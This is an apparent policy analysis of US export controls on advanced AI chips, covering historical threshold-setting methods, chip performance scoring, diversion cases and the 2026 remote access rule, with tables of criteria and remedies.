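The National Academies panel therefore favoured "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through faster innovation. It gave the example of the transistor, where free circulation of information in the early 1950s had helped American electronics and computing companies gain a great lead. The strategy assumed that American industry would put new ideas to use faster than Soviet industry could. The assumption is less safe for China, whose AI companies have come close to matching American models.

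Basic science still faced a choice between secrecy and openness in 2003, when Shea's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* described classification as the federal government's way of limiting the spread of fundamental research results.

### Finding Common Ground: controls that suppliers share

As the Cold War ended, Congress asked for a new approach, and another panel supplied one in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). It was reviewing ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, in which, as the National Academies recorded, Congress had already written the test of a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The panel concentrated on whether a control could work. It listed six conditions for effectiveness:

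- All the countries that have the weapons, or can make them, agree to control trade in them and their component technologies.
- The participating countries agree on the targets.
- They agree on the items.
- The items are actually controllable.
- They agree on licensing and enforcement.
- They answer to one another and agree on sanctions for violations.

The panel expected these conditions to be easier to meet for some threats than for others. Controls aimed at Soviet weapons had one main target and covered advanced goods from relatively few suppliers. Chemical weapons involved many countries and simpler, widely available technology, so the same controls could be burdensome and useless. Chipmaking equipment resembles the Soviet case, and open-weight models are closer to the chemical weapons case. In another report published by the National Academies, a subpanel on computers warned that trying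 to control uncontrollable products damages American competitiveness and undermines the credibility of export controls.

The panel compared eight mechanisms, from a total embargo to a requirement that exporters keep records. An embargo suited wartime or another acute emergency. A ban on selected items made sense when supplier countries agreed on it. When the risk of diversion was low, sellers could export without a licence if they met set conditions. Officials therefore had to decide how strict a control needed to be, as well as whether to have one.

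For East–West trade, the 1991 panel proposed replacing general denial of dual-use goods with presumed approval if the West could verify the end use. The apparent reversal of the Bucy report reflects the different kinds of assurance the two panels were considering. The 1976 task force was judging promises backed by little more than the seller's own checks, while the 1991 panel could point to arms treaties that provided for on-site inspections.

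The panel also complained that officials rarely stated the conditions for lifting a restriction, and it called for enforced time limits on unilateral foreign policy controls. ECRA's optional review after three years is a weak version of this idea. The panel noted that a president could avoid the criteria in export law by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It recommended that the ordinary criteria generally apply to such controls after no more than six months.

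### Cremean's test of AI controls

In *AI Export Controls* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025), Cremean treats the three considerations in section 4817 as a "three-prong test" and applies it to AI hardware and software.

For hardware, the article finds limited short-term benefits and a risk of long-term harm. On foreign development, American firms made 50.2% of the world's chip sales in 2023 and Chinese firms 7%, but China was investing heavily and catching up in some areas. On the domestic effect, China bought 31.4% of the world's chips, and American firms relied on those sales to fund research. On effectiveness, Cremean doubts that allies will keep to the controls and expects Chinese firms to find substitutes. The main example is from 2016, when export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese engineers designed their own, and the machine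 was the world's fastest for two years.

Software does worse on the same test. Anyone can download open-source AI, thieves can copy closed models, and controls would disrupt the international research that American developers depend on. Cremean makes an exception for narrow tools whose military uses outweigh their civilian ones, such as AI that locates targets in satellite images. Cremean generally advises writing controls narrowly, giving them short-term goals and pairing them with domestic investment. Where an item has already spread widely, Cremean recommends that the United States try to dominate the market instead.

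The legal argument overstates the role of section 4817. The section's three considerations apply to identifying emerging and foundational technologies, so they are not a general test for AI controls. Officials must consider them, but they are not pass-or-fail criteria for a technology.

The hardware figures are too broad to support the conclusion. They cover all chips, including those in cars and phones, so they are weak evidence of China's ability to make advanced AI chips or of how much American firms earn from selling them there. The article also cites a $130 billion fall in the market value of affected American firms after the October 2022 controls. That fall reflects what investors expected, whereas section 4817 concerns the development of the technology. The supercomputer example is more relevant, but one success does not show how often Chinese engineers can replace what they lose.

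The article groups closed and open-weight models together as software, though they differ in the ways that matter most for control. It also treats the January 2025 control on closed model weights as a sign that policy was becoming stricter, although the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce it. The broader finding that physical goods are easier to control than copyable files does not depend on these details, and it matches the 1991 panel's emphasis on controllability.

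### A working list

The statute and the panels use different words, but six criteria keep returning.

| Criterion | Question | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the threat | How much would the item help an adversary do serious harm? | Section 4811 and all three panels |
| Foreign availability | Can the adversary buy an equivalent elsewhere or make one? | Sections 4811 and 4817, 1982 panel |
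| Enforceability | Can officials detect and stop forbidden transfers? | Sections 4811 and 4817, 1976 and 1991 panels |
| Cost to one's own side | What does the control do to domestic research, industry and defence? | Sections 4811 and 4817, 1982 and 1991 panels |
| Allied participation | Will other suppliers apply a similar control? | Sections 4811 and 4817, all three panels |
| Less restrictive alternative | Would a milder measure protect security as well? | Section 4811, 1982 and 1991 panels |

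The criteria overlap because foreign availability, enforceability and allied participation all affect how much of the technology a control keeps from its target. Suppose a rival buys its entire supply of an item from the United States, and a ban stops 80% of those sales. If the rival replaces half of the lost supply from other countries, it ends up with 60% of its original supply. Measured by US sales, the ban is 80% effective, but it has cut the rival's supply by only 40%. Allied participation matters here mainly because it reduces how much the rival can replace, so an official who counts it as a separate benefit may be counting the same effect twice.

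### When the criteria conflict

The October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment show how the criteria can conflict. The United States acted before the other main suppliers had agreed to follow. Cremean recounts that Chinese buyers, expecting further restrictions, then received record quantities of equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies while American firms could not sell. The Dutch and Japanese governments later adopted similar controls under American pressure, but only after Chinese chipmakers had received the equipment.

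The reasons to act at once were that the equipment could contribute a great deal to the threat and that large machines are easier to track than files. Foreign availability, allied participation and the cost to American firms were reasons to wait, but Chinese buyers could have used the delay to stock up on American machines as well.

The panels' methods give different answers on these facts. The control fails the Corson panel's standard for university research, which requires every condition to hold, because friendly countries could supply the equipment and did not yet have matching controls. The Bucy report's method gives priority to cases that stand out on its questions, and it supports strict control of keystone manufacturing equipment. Section 4811 allows either choice, since it discourages unilateral controls on widely available items but lets the government impose such controls to protect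 a specific national security interest.

Two officials could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the control. One might think that even a few months of Chinese stockpiling would do lasting damage, while the other might care more about keeping allies willing to cooperate for the next decade. Neither ECRA nor the panels specify how to weigh months of delay against lost sales and allied goodwill. Officials have to get those weights from a security doctrine, and someone who expects decisive AI systems within two years will weigh delay much more heavily than someone who expects a long industrial contest.

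Without weights, the six criteria can decide between options only when one does at least as well as every alternative on all six and better on at least one. In October 2022, neither acting alone nor waiting for the Netherlands and Japan met that standard.

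## Where can a technical threshold be drawn so that it holds?

Officials who control a technology have to specify which items the control covers. For computers and chips, they usually set a numerical limit and require a licence for any product above it. They can set the limit so low that it covers goods anyone can buy, or so high that it misses the goods that matter. American officials struggled to set a limit for supercomputers in the 1990s, and a method from that period is still a good test of whether a limit is defensible.

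### The two-bound method

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) developed the method in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study funded by the Commerce Department. They started from three premises: some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems, and these computers have features that make control possible. The control has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and it cannot work if the third is false.

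The lower bound is the level of performance that officials can no longer control. That level is the performance of the fastest computers that countries of concern can make or get from non-Western sources, or of the fastest Western computers that nobody can keep track of, whichever is higher. Machines are hard to track if they are small and cheap, sell in large numbers through dealers, or have a busy second-hand market. Upgrades also make machines harder to control. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18, and a customer could buy the small version and add processors later without the maker's help. The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale.

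The upper bound depends on how much computing power the worrying applications require. The study reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, but most records showed which computers people had or wanted. The researchers therefore interviewed some engineers and asked for the weakest machine that would still do the job. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed, since a missile warning that arrives an hour late is useless. The least demanding application that needs more than the lower bound sets the upper bound, because any higher limit would leave the computers it needs uncontrolled.

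A threshold is defensible only if at least one application of concern needs more than the lower bound, the level below which technology cannot be controlled. If none does, any limit would either be unenforceable or restrict no application of concern.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The study put the lower bound in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of military applications, including acoustic sensor development and radar image processing, began at around 7,000 Mtops, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000. A limit anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have protected almost the same applications. Many older reasons for control had already disappeared. Countries could design a first-generation nuclear weapon and do a good deal of codebreaking with computers below the lower bound.

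The researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Even a well-chosen limit would soon be out of date, and earlier limits had aged just as badly. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics after winning the 1992 election, an employee asked for higher limits because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. Officials raised the limit repeatedly:

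| Year | Limit in Mtops | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers under a US–Japan agreement |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same agreement |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 1999 | 12,300 | The same buyers |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same buyers |

Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least once a year, because the government tended to wait until industry complaints forced it to act. They also thought those who wanted looser controls should share the burden of proving that an application no longer needed a controllable machine.

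Updating the lower bound was fairly easy, since analysts could work from sales catalogues and estimates of how many machines were in use, but the upper bound was harder. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, found that the executive branch had not established at what performance levels countries of concern could use these computers for military purposes other than nuclear weapons work. A follow-up to the Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded the same year that controls were still viable but much weaker. It found few applications that were extremely important, likely to be pursued by a country of concern, and severely held back without a computer whose export could be controlled.

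### How BIS scores an AI chip

BIS applied a similar idea to AI chips in October 2022. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), rewards both speed and numerical precision. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in AI calculations. MAC_TOPS is how many trillions of these steps a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles MAC_TOPS because each step contains two operations, then multiplies by b, the bit length of the numbers. Chipmakers' published speeds already count both operations, so the score is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

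Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On 16-bit numbers the H100 is half as fast, so it gets the same score. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS ignores those. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, manages 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

296 × 8 = 2,368

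The H100 is therefore about 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by this measure.

### Designing chips to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its processing performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, nearly the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It slowed the H100's connection in the same way to make the H800, which kept the H100's score of 15,832. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, China could buy the H800 even though its score was more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, adjusting its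 software to cope with the slower connections.

A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the condition on connection speed, which, as CSET points out, was the one Nvidia had designed around. In its place BIS introduced performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres, and two classes of data-centre chip:

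| Class | Conditions, either of which is enough |
|---|---|
| Stricter | Score of at least 4,800; or score of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 |
| Milder | Score from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or score of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters could sell chips in the milder class to China without a licence if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

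The density conditions were meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Suppose a chip measures 800 square millimetres and scores 4,800, for a density of 6. If a manufacturer splits the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 but has the same density, so all three remain in the stricter class. Four equal chips would score 1,200 each and fall outside both classes, but the buyer would have to connect more of them.

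The H100 is plainly in the stricter class. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's score is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, a margin of just over 1%, and its density is below 3.2, the level at which a chip with a lower score could still be controlled. Nvidia's other two export chips also fell just under the limits. The L2 scored about 1,544, under the 1,600 limit, and the L20 scored about 1,912 with a density of 3.1.

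*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the 2023 rule as evidence that imperfect definitions can still work, because smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That is true of the H800, which the new rule covered, but the H20 was another legal workaround. The H20 runs trained models well because its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and memory does not count towards the chip score. Goodman and colleagues had criticised Mtops for a similar omission, noting that two computers with equal scores could differ greatly in usefulness because of their memory or internal connections.

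### Why a limit on single chips cannot cap the total

The supercomputer method assumed that one machine did one job. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of chips at once, so slower chips are still useful to a buyer who can get enough of them and connect them well. For example, BIS later proposed to control a model's weights at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. At 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, about 33,000 H100s or 217,000 H20s could finish a run of that size in 90 days. A limit that permits the H20 therefore makes the run more expensive but does not prevent it.

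A control may still be worthwhile if it only raises an adversary's expenses. Goodman and colleagues counted a control as partly successful if it forced an adversary to spend more money, time and effort. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, its most powerful chip in 2025, delivers 5.16 times the processing performance per dollar of the H20. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, that advantage fell to 2.57 times for Chinese buyers whose purchases were approved.

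The lower bound also depends on whether it is measured by performance per chip or by total computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C is only marginally less powerful than Nvidia's H200, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Per chip, then, China can obtain performance far above 4,800 without American help, and the 1990s method seems to imply a much higher limit. But Del Sozzo and colleagues also put Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect that share to fall to 2.2% in 2027, so the lower bound is much lower when measured by total computing power. The total is the better measure for AI because a few excellent chips cannot train a leading model or serve millions of users. Huawei's best chip alone therefore does not justify selling China the H200 in large numbers.

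Leaving a limit unchanged had opposite effects in the two periods. Ordinary computers overtook the supercomputer limits, so officials ended up trying to control workstations. The AI limits grew stricter relative to the American frontier, because the performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 1.4 years. By 2025 the best chip available in the United States scored 23.6 times as high as the best one Nvidia could freely sell to China. Allowing sales of the H200 to China cut that ratio to 3.54, the same as it would have been under the 2022 rule. These ratios compare single chips and don't measure the gap between the two countries' total supplies.

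### Country tiers and quantity caps

BIS tried to limit total shipments directly in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule used the chip score to add up shipments as well as to test individual products, and it divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy almost without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced what Woodward and Rogoyski describe as near-total restriction. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

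There were several ways to buy more. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security conditions could qualify for its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud providers could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group.

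Caps of this kind close the gap left by a limit on single chips, because weaker chips also count toward the allowance. However, officials have to count shipments across many sellers and years. They also have to justify the level of the cap. Under the assumptions used above, a country that put 50,000 H100s in one cluster could complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in about two months. The cap would have limited how many such models a country could train, but would not have prevented the first.

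Allies objected mainly to how the rule grouped countries. It put 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group, although the EU is a single market and most of the 17 were in NATO. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS said it would withdraw it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the withdrawal left the underlying legal authority intact, so a future administration could impose caps again.

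The Diffusion Rule applied the same cap to countries with very different risks, and calculating the number more carefully would not have fixed that. A cap on countries with a record of diverting chips to China would be easier to defend than one on Portugal, so the protests against the rule do not show that quantity caps are a mistake.

### Is any exact number arbitrary?

The exact value of a threshold can be arbitrary even when the range it falls in is justified. Nobody can show that a chip scoring 2,400 is dangerous and one scoring 2,399 is safe, and critics sometimes conclude from this that the whole limit is arbitrary. The supercomputer case shows why that does not follow. In 1995, an official choosing between 5,500 and 6,500 Mtops had no strong reason to prefer either, but the choice hardly mattered because both were above the level that could not be controlled and below what the main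 military applications needed.

A limit of 9,000 Mtops would have been worse because it would have released computers needed for the first cluster of military applications. A limit of 3,000 would have covered machines that officials couldn't track. A range is arbitrary if officials can't give reasons like these, and so can't say what would be lost by doubling the limit or gained by halving it.

The AI limits have some justification, because they roughly separate older chips from newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rules cover none of Nvidia's data-centre chips from before 2019 and most of those released since 2020. But a difference between generations does not show which chips an adversary needs. BIS said in 2023 that it wanted to cover chips "useful for training advanced AI with military applications", which also describes weaker chips in larger numbers. The band for single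 chips is therefore less well supported than the one for supercomputers in 1995. A band for total computing power would be easier to justify, because analysts can compare China's supply with what particular training runs require.

*Building on the Basics* also warned against placing a limit among machines with similar performance, because buyers can cross it with a small upgrade and better software can make up for differences of tens of percent. The H20's margin of just over 1% shows how little separates a permitted chip from a restricted one. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware limits are imperfect proxies for the military use of AI, and that officials will keep lowering them as Chinese companies find ways to use weaker chips. Eventually the limits could cover every chip, at enormous cost to American firms. A properly measured lower bound would keep the limits from falling indefinitely,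 because there is no point in restricting computing power that China can obtain in the same quantity without American chips.

### Should rules on end use replace numbers?

Critics of numerical limits may prefer rules based on how buyers use the technology. Such rules would spare civilian buyers, as ITIF wants, but officials would have to find out how a buyer uses a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing controls already assume someone can verify end use, detect diversion and prevent restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide a way to do any of this. By contrast, the seller can calculate a chip's score before the chip leaves the factory, and officials can check the calculation.

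Numerical thresholds can also be combined with end-use rules. From 1996, officials had to review and license computer exports to countries such as China and Russia if the computer's processing power exceeded 2,000 Mtops for a military buyer or 7,000 Mtops for a civilian one. Goodman and colleagues suggested choosing which sales to review by a profile that also included memory, connection speed and physical size. Under a similar profile for AI chips, the H20's large, fast memory would have counted against it from the start.

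A combined system needs more staff than a simple cut-off, because officials have to investigate buyers as well as check specifications. A higher limit for civilian buyers makes sense only where officials can verify the end use, which was also the 1991 panel's condition for approving East–West trade.

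## Can limits on chips and rented computing power be enforced?

A seller can work out a chip's score before shipping it, but after the sale officials have to find out where the chip is, who ultimately owns the company that has it, and who uses it remotely. A chip can be in a Malaysian data centre and belong to a Malaysian company, yet be used only to train a model for a customer in Beijing. American rules began to cover the chip's destination in October 2022, the buyer's ownership in November 2023 and remote use in November 2026.

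### What is known about diversion

Diversion usually involves an intermediary company in a country that can lawfully receive the chips. The company orders them, declares itself the end user and sends them on. Nobody reports a successful diversion, so researchers infer the total from court cases, press investigations and resale offers. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A range this wide is compatible with very different views of how well the controls work.

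A federal indictment in New York gives the most detailed account of a single alleged scheme. Prosecutors filed it on March 17, 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which links the case to the American server maker Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that the company then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

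That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not say that all of them reached China. They give a figure for only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went there unlawfully. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 12,750 chips. If prosecutors prove that allegation, one group moved more chips in a few weeks than the low end of CNAS's range for all of 2024, which would make that low end hard to believe.

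Other cases are smaller or described in less detail. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that one defendant was awaiting sentencing and two more were in custody. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026) reports charges against three people accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand. Prosecutions reveal the methods investigators have detected but provide little evidence of the share of diversion they miss.

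Reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, give even larger figures. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* put Nvidia chip sales to China through the same relationship at more than $7 billion. Neither figure estimates illegal shipments. If Megaspeed's chips physically went to China without a licence, they were diverted. If a Chinese parent owned the buyer, the sale needed a licence wherever the chips went. But if an independent company kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it was probably acting lawfully until November 2026.

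According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that Commerce, the lead department, did not. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

BIS has few people for this work, with a staff of several hundred who also oversee trade in many other technologies. Congress gave it $191 million in fiscal 2024 and about $235 million in fiscal 2026. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice the 2026 budget.

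### How a rule on ownership fell into doubt

The 2022 chip controls depended mainly on destination, so a Chinese company could still buy the chips through a subsidiary in another country. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

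The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the 2023 requirement, for the most powerful chips, from the section on end users into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters had reason to wonder whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, stated that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

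A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). However, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the May 2025 announcement as having "created the opening", and adds that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported in the meantime. Both accounts can be true, because a requirement can remain in the regulations while sellers doubt that anyone will enforce it.

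The guidance did not recover chips that had already shipped. BIS let bona fide data-centre operators continue using and servicing them until further notice. Chips stay useful for several years, so those shipped during a year of uncertainty about the rules can add to Chinese companies' computing power long after that year ends.

Ownership remains a weak point elsewhere in the rules. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed until January 10, 2027 a rule that would apply restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

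### What the November 2026 rule covers

After the May guidance, a Chinese company could still rent advanced chips from a foreign data centre that it did not own. On November 16, 2026, the government released an interim final rule to close that route. The rule took effect three days later.

The rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to chips for data centres "wherever located" that give companies from Macau or countries under US arms embargoes access to a significant volume of computing power. Coverage therefore depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a data centre in Ireland that rents enough computing power to a Chinese developer falls under the rule. Press accounts differ on whom the rule covers, and Johnson describes new restrictions on data centres located in the embargoed countries.

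The threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster that size would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, under the assumptions used earlier, so the limit covers customers far smaller than the leading developers. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a unified whole. A customer could therefore stay below it by renting smaller amounts at unconnected sites. Those rentals would be poorly suited to training one very large model but more useful for running finished models.

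The rule also applies after the original sale. If a data centre later starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Putting a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Sellers are responsible for what they know, and US export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. A seller therefore cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring obvious warning signs.

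BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat. But a company could use many of the same chips to train a language model, so someone has to check what the chips are used for as well as who is paying for them.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, from November 19, 2026 to February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. Operators that relied on BIS's old exemption for cloud computing have a reason to contest them.

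According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, part of that exemption survives. The licence requirement applies to chips that leave the United States, or that pass to someone else or are put to a new use abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in the United States therefore appears to fall outside the rule.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the required reports are made. They still fall under the rule on Chinese customers, so an American cloud company in Malaysia cannot rent unlimited computing power to a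 developer in Beijing.

Grouping countries by diversion risk avoids the Diffusion Rule's main fault, but it still burdens honest companies in the five countries and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. BIS also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions and tighter licensing, against governments that tolerate evasion. These threats may encourage governments to police their own markets, but could also reduce the cooperation with the United States that inspections depend on.

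The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips made in third countries. Chipmakers must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under the strictest controls, and BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a restricted destination.

Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List. That seems right, because Chinese customers can move from a blacklisted provider to another, whereas the rule applies to all of them. But the rule also gives BIS many more companies to watch.

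BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This matters for enforcement because BIS licensing officers must apply conditions that other agencies drafted. The government is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and may still revise the rule.

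### What each remedy checks, and whom it trusts

| Remedy | What it checks | Who has to be reliable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and inspections | The declared buyer, and the goods present on one day | Buyers, resellers and the host government | Goods that leave before or after the visit |
| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | The chipmaker and the operators of reference servers | Remote users |
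| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and how much | The provider | Hidden owners and resale |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Whether the chip has permission to run, or how it is used | The chipmaker and whoever controls the permissions | Physical tampering and design flaws |

**Documents and inspections** are the main enforcement tools now, and the New York indictment shows how they can fail. The defendants allegedly used false records to present the Southeast Asian company as the end user. They also allegedly stored thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading serial numbers was not enough to verify where the real servers were.

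A more demanding inspection need not cover many more servers. If 10% of the servers in a warehouse are fakes, an inspector who turns on 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If all of them are fakes, testing one is enough. But even a perfect inspection shows only what was in the warehouse that day, and American officials need the host country's cooperation to carry it out.

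Some newer rules also depend heavily on statements from the parties. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires exporters to certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). The rule also requires a laboratory test, but the test can confirm only the chip's performance, not who will use it after delivery.

Location verification uses signal travel time to check how far a chip is from a trusted server. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore receives a genuine reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Delaying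 the reply can only make the chip appear farther away than it is.

A replica server would fail this test because it has no valid key. The test also works without access to the building or help from the host government. But a thief who extracts the key could impersonate the chip, and a chip that never replies may be in China or switched off. Officials would have to investigate chips that don't reply, starting with large groups that stop replying at the same time.

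The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips before export and make exporters report signs of diversion. The idea has already caused commercial problems for Nvidia in China, where the internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Lawmakers could reduce such suspicion by limiting the mechanism to proof of location and letting outside experts inspect its design.

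**Customer checks by cloud providers** address the problem that location verification does not solve. A provider can require proof of identity and ownership and see how much computing power each customer uses and for how long. But it earns money from the customers it checks, which weakens it as an enforcer. A customer may also be renting on behalf of someone else, which is why the November rule covers indirect as well as direct access.

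The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would let BIS directly control foreign users' remote access to covered technology. This could include access to data centres inside the United States, where no chip crosses a border. BIS would still have to decide what providers must check and how to audit them. This bill and the Chip Security Act will both lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Requiring checks on people who use AI models raises different problems, because models have far more customers than large computing clusters do.

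Mechanisms built into chips could go further. A chip might slow down unless it periodically receives a new permission, or be unable to join a cluster above a set size. In more ambitious designs, a secure processor beside the chip would check the chip's computations against agreed rules, and a protective enclosure would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Such a design could verify how the chip is used without relying on an inspector or a cloud provider's honesty.

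It would also give a great deal of power to whoever controls the permissions. A stolen key, a design flaw or a political decision could disable chips in allied countries' hospitals and laboratories. Location checks are a better first step because a failed check can lead to an investigation without shutting down any chips.

### How much leakage can a control bear?

Suppose a rival would buy 1 million advanced chips a year if it could, and can make the equivalent of another 200,000 itself. Without a ban, it gets 1.2 million. The table shows what happens if smugglers replace some of the lost purchases, leaving aside any effect of the ban on the rival's own production:

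| Share of lost purchases replaced by smuggling | Rival's total supply | Reduction compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200,000 | 83% |
| 15% | 350,000 | 71% |
| 40% | 600,000 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,200,000 | 0% |

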